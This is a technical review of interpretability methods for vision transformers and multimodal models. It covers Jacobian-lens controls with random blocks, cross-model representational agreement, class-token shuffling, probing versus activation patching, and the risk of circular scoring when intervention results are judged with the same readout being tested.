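A random-block control keeps the labels but resets the encoder's transformer blocks to random weights. The researcher repeats the whole analysis and counts only the difference between the two results as evidence about what the blocks learned. The researcher can either keep the trained head, which shows how much of the result comes from that head, or fit a new head to the random encoder, which shows how much the fitting procedure can get from the images and labels alone.

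The result with random blocks is usually better than chance. An untrained ViT still passes on information about colours and edges, so a probe can learn that sharks tend to appear in blue pictures. A lens on an earlier layer has a further source of apparent success. The Jacobian lens gives each class a direction at layer $\ell$ by carrying the head's weights $w$ backwards through the average derivative $J_\ell$. Each block computes $x+f(x)$, whose derivative is the identity plus the derivative of $f$. If the random blocks change the vector only a little, then

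$$J_\ell \approx I, \qquad v = J_\ell^\top w \approx w$$

The directions at layer $\ell$ are then nearly copies of the head's weights. If "cat" and "dog" are close together in the head, they will also be close together at every earlier layer, even though the blocks have learned nothing.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, by Ross Murphy and Gabriel Brostow, measures this effect in ten language models. The J-spaces of different model families had a centred kernel alignment (CKA) of 0.78. With random blocks and the trained vocabulary matrix, the CKA was still 0.57, so most of the agreement was available without learned blocks.

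Murphy and Brostow calculate how a vision encoder's final class token responds to changes in the patches. The skip connections don't lead directly from a patch to the class token, so the effect has to pass through at least one attention layer. But a large random matrix roughly preserves the angles between vectors, so a random attention layer can still pass much of the head's geometry backwards.

### J-space in supervised, DINO and CLIP encoders

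Murphy and Brostow asked whether image encoders and language models organise the same concepts in similar ways. They used 161 ImageNet class names that are single vocabulary entries in all 23 of their language models. At a layer 87% of the way through each network, they found the ten names whose directions were closest to that of each name. If $m$ is the average share of these neighbours that two models have in common, their agreement is

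$$A = \frac{m-\kappa}{1-\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{10}{160}$$

Here $\kappa$ is the overlap expected by chance. The score, called mutual 10-nearest-neighbour overlap, is 0 for chance and 1 for identical neighbours. The table's last column converts the scores back into numbers of neighbours. "Activations" are the average vectors for images of each class, which require no head.

| Image encoders | What the comparison uses | Agreement with language models | Shared neighbours out of ten |
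|---|---|---|---|
| 19 supervised ViTs | J-space, native head | 0.245 | 2.9 |
| 19 supervised ViTs | Activations | 0.227 | 2.8 |
| 14 DINOv2 and DINOv3 encoders | Activations | 0.215 | 2.6 |
| The same 14 with random blocks | J-space, refitted linear classifier | 0.174 | 2.3 |
| 14 DINOv2 and DINOv3 encoders | J-space, fitted linear classifier | 0.140 | 1.9 |

The supervised ViTs were trained on class numbers, without any text. Shuffling the names within broad categories reduced their agreement to 0.068, so the agreement depends on more than separating animals from objects. Murphy and Brostow also tested whether the directions have the expected effects. They used some of the classes to fit a rotation from a language model's J-space to a ViT's, then used the rotation to map the direction for a class left out of the fit. Adding the mapped direction to every patch raised the odds of that class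 about twentyfold on average, and the effect was positive for all 437 pairs of models. The effect was much weaker than that of the ViT's own direction, and two thirds of the rise in the logit was shared with closely related classes. In a random-block control, the effect of steering fell from 6.39 to 1.81 nats (units of the natural logarithm of the odds), so most of it depended on the learned blocks.

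The DINO encoders gave the opposite result. Their activations agreed with language models almost as well as those of the supervised ViTs, but their J-spaces agreed less than those of untrained encoders with a refitted classifier. Agreement also fell by 0.022 for each tenfold increase in model size, with a 95% interval from −0.046 to −0.002. The random-block control shows that a classifier can reach at least 0.140 without DINO's training, so the DINO encoders' J-space agreement of 0.140 is not evidence of even a modest success, although it is well above the 0.014 obtained by shuffling the names.

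For the contrastive models, Murphy and Brostow used the text encoder as the head. They tested four CLIP models and three SigLIP 2 models on 296 object names. Image encoders with random weights agreed with one another at 0.40 to 0.77, about as well as trained ones did (0.41 to 0.64), because the geometry came from the trained text encoder. Murphy and Brostow then removed the similarity between words that could be predicted from the text encoder and the layer that pools the image tokens. The remaining agreement with language models was 0.07 to 0.13 for CLIP and 0.02 to 0.03 for SigLIP 2, compared with 0.15 for the activations of base-size image encoders.

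### Does the readout have to be trained with the encoder?

Murphy and Brostow conclude that J-space agreement "appears to require an end-to-end semantic readout", meaning a head with meaningful outputs that is trained together with the encoder. If so, fitting even an accurate classifier to DINO after DINO has been trained would not produce this agreement.

Their CLIP result fits this conclusion poorly. CLIP's text encoder is such a readout, yet most of the agreement disappeared when they subtracted the text encoder's geometry. The test may have been too strict. CLIP's loss trains the image encoder to match the text encoder, so subtracting the text encoder's geometry also removes anything the image encoder learned from it. Murphy and Brostow made a similar subtraction for language models, where agreement of 0.54 CKA remained in the late layers, but they give no such figure for the supervised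 ViTs. It is therefore uncertain how much of the 0.245 would remain after the same subtraction that was applied to CLIP.

V-JEPA 2, a video encoder from Meta, is a more direct counterexample. It was trained without labels, by predicting hidden parts of videos. Meta then froze it and trained a classifier on top to recognise 174 actions, such as pushing something from left to right. The classifier is an added readout, but Murphy and Brostow found that V-JEPA 2's J-space agreed with the J-spaces of two supervised video models as strongly as those two agreed with each other. Resetting the encoder's blocks sharply reduced the agreement, so the classifier didn't supply all of it.

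Steering also worked. The researchers fitted a rotation on 139 actions and used it to carry the directions for 35 other actions between V-JEPA 2 and the supervised models. Across all their video comparisons, including those with V-JEPA 2, steering changed the receiving model's top prediction to the intended action for 48–68% of clips. When they shuffled the pairs used to fit the rotation, it did so for at most 0.2%.

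V-JEPA 2's success and DINO's failure are hard to compare because the tests differed in several ways. The video models were compared with one another, and all had a head trained on the same 174 labels, while DINO was compared with language models. V-JEPA 2's classifier also had four attention layers before its linear layer, whereas DINO's was a single linear layer. The attention layers can adapt the encoder's vectors to the task, which makes agreement between models easier, but it also means that part of the computation behind the class scores happens in the readout rather than the encoder.

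A linear classifier could also hide a similarity that DINO's vectors do contain. Suppose the average vectors are (10, 1) for terriers and (10, −1) for spaniels, which point in almost the same direction. Within each breed, the first entry has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 0.01. If the vectors are normally distributed, the best linear classifier divides each average by these variances:

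$$w_{\mathrm{terrier}} = (0.1,\,100), \qquad w_{\mathrm{spaniel}} = (0.1,\,-100)$$

The weights are almost exact opposites, because the classifier has to separate the breeds and the second entry separates them best. The activations would place terriers beside spaniels, as a language model presumably does, while the classifier's weights would place them far apart. An untrained encoder couldn't separate breeds so finely, which might explain why its classifier agreed slightly better with language models. Murphy and Brostow don't test this explanation, but they could by replacing the classifier's weights with each class's average vector and carrying that back through the same derivatives.

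Agreement with language models is also an indirect measure of whether a readout describes DINO correctly. DINO might group images by shape or viewpoint in ways that language doesn't, and an accurate readout would then agree poorly with language models. The paper reports no steering experiment on the DINO encoders, so the evidence concerns only how their class directions are arranged. It is good reason to distrust J-space similarities obtained with a linear ImageNet classifier, but it doesn't show that every attribution made with such a classifier is wrong.

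### Class tokens contain labels that later layers don't need

A probe can correctly show what information a layer contains and still mislead about what the encoder uses. *Early information in ViT CLS tokens is not used*, a January 2026 lab note, describes a simple test of this on the class token (CLS). The experimenter fitted linear probes to the class token at each layer of five encoders: a supervised ViT, DeiT, BEiT, DINOv2 and CLIP. In all five, the probes' accuracy at predicting ImageNet labels rose gradually with depth.

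The experimenter then took batches of 128 images and shuffled the class tokens among them at a chosen layer. For example, the patches from a goldfinch image might continue through the network with the class token from a teapot image. If later layers relied on the label information in that token, the model should have made many more mistakes. Accuracy hardly changed unless the shuffling took place in the last few layers.

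This is stronger evidence than removing the information would have been, because the later layers received information about the wrong image and still produced the right answer. The patches probably still contain what the early class token had collected from them, and later attention layers collect it again. Vilas and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this, because the patches in them acquired class information without any input from the class token.

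The five models are not equally good tests because their final classifiers use different tokens. CLIP's classifier in this experiment used only the average of the patches, so shuffling the class token could hardly have mattered. DINOv2's used both the class token and the patch average. When the experimenter turned off the average, DINOv2 lost roughly the same amount of accuracy wherever the shuffling took place, and shuffling at the last layer reduced its accuracy to chance. The original finding therefore isn't just a result of DINOv2's classifier relying on the patches when the class token is shuffled.

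The lab note also applies the supervised ViT's final classifier to earlier class tokens. At layer 5, the correct class ranked first for about 10% of images, while class identifiability, the rank-based score that Vilas and colleagues introduced, was about 95%, which corresponds to an average rank of around 50 out of 1,000. Depending on the score, a researcher could describe the layer as containing little information about the class or as nearly identifying it. Neither score shows that the rest of the network can work without this token's information.

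"Not used" here refers to class scores. In *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) set the class token to zero after every block of a small DINOv2 and used the patches to outline objects. The average overlap with the true outlines fell from 70.8% to 33.7%. In a version with register tokens, it fell by less than one percentage point. The patches of some DINOv2 models may therefore depend on the class token even when the final class score doesn't. However, zeros are such unusual inputs that the size of the drop is hard to interpret.

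### Information and influence in a model that counts

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) fine-tuned a ViT-B/32 to count black squares and rectangles, then compared probes with interventions in that model. The pictures contained one to ten objects, each filling whole patches, and the model counted correctly in every picture.

They intervened with activation patching, which copies a vector from one run of the model into another. They ran the model on a picture with two objects and on a copy with one object removed. Then they replaced a token in one run with the same token from the other, ran the remaining layers, and checked whether the predicted count changed. They also trained linear probes to read the total count from individual tokens.

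| Token | Middle layers: probe | Middle layers: patching | Final layers: probe | Final layers: patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch containing an object | Inaccurate | Changes the count | Above 90% | No effect |
| Class token | Above 90% | No effect | Above 90% | Changes the count |

The most surprising result came from object patches in the middle layers. The researchers copied the patch of an object that was in both pictures, so the copying didn't add or remove an object. The predicted count still changed from one to two, or from two to one, to match the picture the patch came from. The patch must therefore have carried information about the other object, even though a probe couldn't reliably read the count from it.

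That influence was imprecise. In a picture reduced from four objects to one, copying the remaining object's patch from the original raised the predicted count to two, not four. Such a patch seems to carry a partial signal that later layers combine with other signals. The probes were trained on only 750 images, so more data might have revealed more information about the count in the middle layers. The small training set wouldn't explain the result in the final layers, where the probes read the count accurately from object patches but patching had no effect.

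*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports similar mismatches in two models that handle both text and images. In Chameleon-7B, probes succeeded over a wide range of early layers, but interventions worked only in a small part of that range. In part of BAGEL, probes identified particular layers, but intervening along a single direction in those layers had no effect.

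Even the model's own head can be used to decode information that doesn't affect the model's answer. In every ViT that Vilas and colleagues tested on ImageNet-S, the share of images where the correct class ranked first in at least one final-layer patch was higher than the model's accuracy. The correct class could therefore be decoded from a patch in some images that the model misclassified. The native head defines the model's output, but researchers still need to intervene on the vectors to learn which ones produced it.

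### Changing the vectors without breaking the encoder

If a readout labels a direction "goldfinch", a researcher can test that label by removing the direction, replacing its value with the value from another image, or adding more of it. The intervention has to come before the last block, so that at least one block still processes the changed vectors. It also has to keep those vectors plausible, because almost any encoder will fail on inputs unlike those it was trained on.

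Parodi and colleagues show how much the choice of replacement matters. They replaced the four register tokens in small DINOv2 and DINOv3 models after every block and measured ImageNet accuracy with a linear probe. Accuracy stayed within about a point of the original when they used the average register, random noise with the same mean and variance, or registers from other images. Setting the registers to zero reduced accuracy from 67.3% to 48.4% in DINOv2 and from 62.0% to 25.4% in DINOv3, which on its own would have made the registers look essential.

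A probe could also read the class from individual registers, so probing and zeroing both suggested that the registers' content mattered. The other replacements showed that these models need something that resembles a register, but it doesn't have to carry information about the particular image, at least for the tasks tested. By contrast, replacing the class token with its average at every layer reduced classification to chance.

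Control interventions are as important as interventions on the direction being tested. Removing the "goldfinch" direction should lower the goldfinch score more than removing a random direction of similar importance, and should leave most other scores unchanged. Otherwise, the removal may only have damaged the encoder in general.

### Scoring the result without going in a circle

Huang and Chang's model had a counting head, so they could see whether the count had changed. A DINO encoder returns a vector, so checking whether an intervention made the output less like a goldfinch requires an added readout. If the test uses the same readout it is meant to check, the result may be guaranteed.

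Suppose the second entry of an encoder's final vector $(2,1)$ represents daylight, but a faulty readout with weights $(0,1)$ labels that entry "duck". If a researcher adds $(0,1)$ to the vector, the "duck" score rises from 1 to 2 as predicted. This seems to confirm the label, even though the vector contains nothing about ducks. Adding the direction at an earlier layer is only a partly better test, because skip connections would carry some of it to the final vector even if the blocks in between were random.

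Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention*, provide a real example. They trained linear probes to estimate how far away each part of a scene was, using large DINOv2, MAE and iBOT encoders. They then found the $k$ most important directions in a probe's weights $W$, kept only the part of the encoder's vectors $Z$ along those directions, and scored the result with the same frozen probe. If $V_k$ contains the $k$ directions, the new prediction is

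$$(Z V_k V_k^\top)\,W^\top = Z\,(W V_k V_k^\top)^\top = Z\,W_k^\top$$

where $W_k$ is the probe with all but its $k$ strongest directions removed. The calculation appears to change the encoder's vectors, but it is identical to leaving them alone and simplifying the probe. No later block processes the altered vectors, so the encoder can't respond to the change.

The study's setup also partly determines the results of its comparisons. Random directions did very badly, but the combined vectors have 4,096 entries, so 32 random directions keep less than 1% of the probe's squared weights on average. The directions left after removing the important ones also did badly. If the study removed one direction for each of the probe's 256 outputs, the rest would contribute exactly nothing for any encoder, trained or not.

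With 32 directions, MAE's probe kept more than 98% of its accuracy, while DINOv2's probe needed at least 64 for its accuracy to level off. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the readable information about depth is concentrated in few directions, which is reasonable as a statement about what a linear probe uses. Testing whether the encoder uses those directions would require removing them at a middle layer and running the remaining blocks.

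A second readout makes the test less circular. Balasubramanian and colleagues chose components of DINO through CLIP's text space but judged their removal by accuracy on the Waterbirds photographs, so the score didn't depend on CLIP's names being right. Parodi and colleagues used several measures, which didn't always agree. Zeroing DINOv2's registers lowered the score by 18.9 points with the linear probe, but by only 0.6 points when the task was to match two altered views of the same photograph by nearest neighbour. This may be partly because the tasks differ. It may also be because a fixed probe can fail when an intervention moves all the vectors in the same way, even though the distances between images stay the same.

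A language model attached to the encoder can also be used to test which of the encoder's features matter. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model that counts black stones relies on the number information that probes find in its vision encoder. Masking the patches of one to five stones should lower the count by the same number, and the paper concludes that these patches drive the count. But masking a stone's patch hides the stone, so the count should fall whether or not the model uses the direction that the probe found. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) replaces vectors that probes read accurately with the dataset's average vector and measures the effect on answers to questions about diagrams. This test has a similar weakness because it removes everything the vectors contained, not just the property in question. In both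 cases, whether a feature matters also depends on the language model.

Some scores need no added readout. Parodi and colleagues compared the final patch vectors before and after each intervention. With plausible replacement registers, the cosine similarity was at least 0.998 in DINOv3 and about 0.95 in DINOv2, compared with roughly 0.6 after zeroing the registers. This is direct evidence that DINOv3's patches barely depend on what its registers contain. Saini and colleagues altered images in 153 ways that all produced the same pixel error. Their label-free lens predicted how far DINOv2's output would move much better than the size of the change in the first block did.

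For the original DINO, researchers can also check whether an intervention changes the prototype probabilities, since its training head is public. MAE's demonstration decoder allows a similar check on reconstructed pixels. These scores come from the models' own training, so they avoid the circularity completely. But they can show only that a direction affects the output. Researchers still need labels, text or a person looking at pictures to decide that the direction represents "goldfinch".
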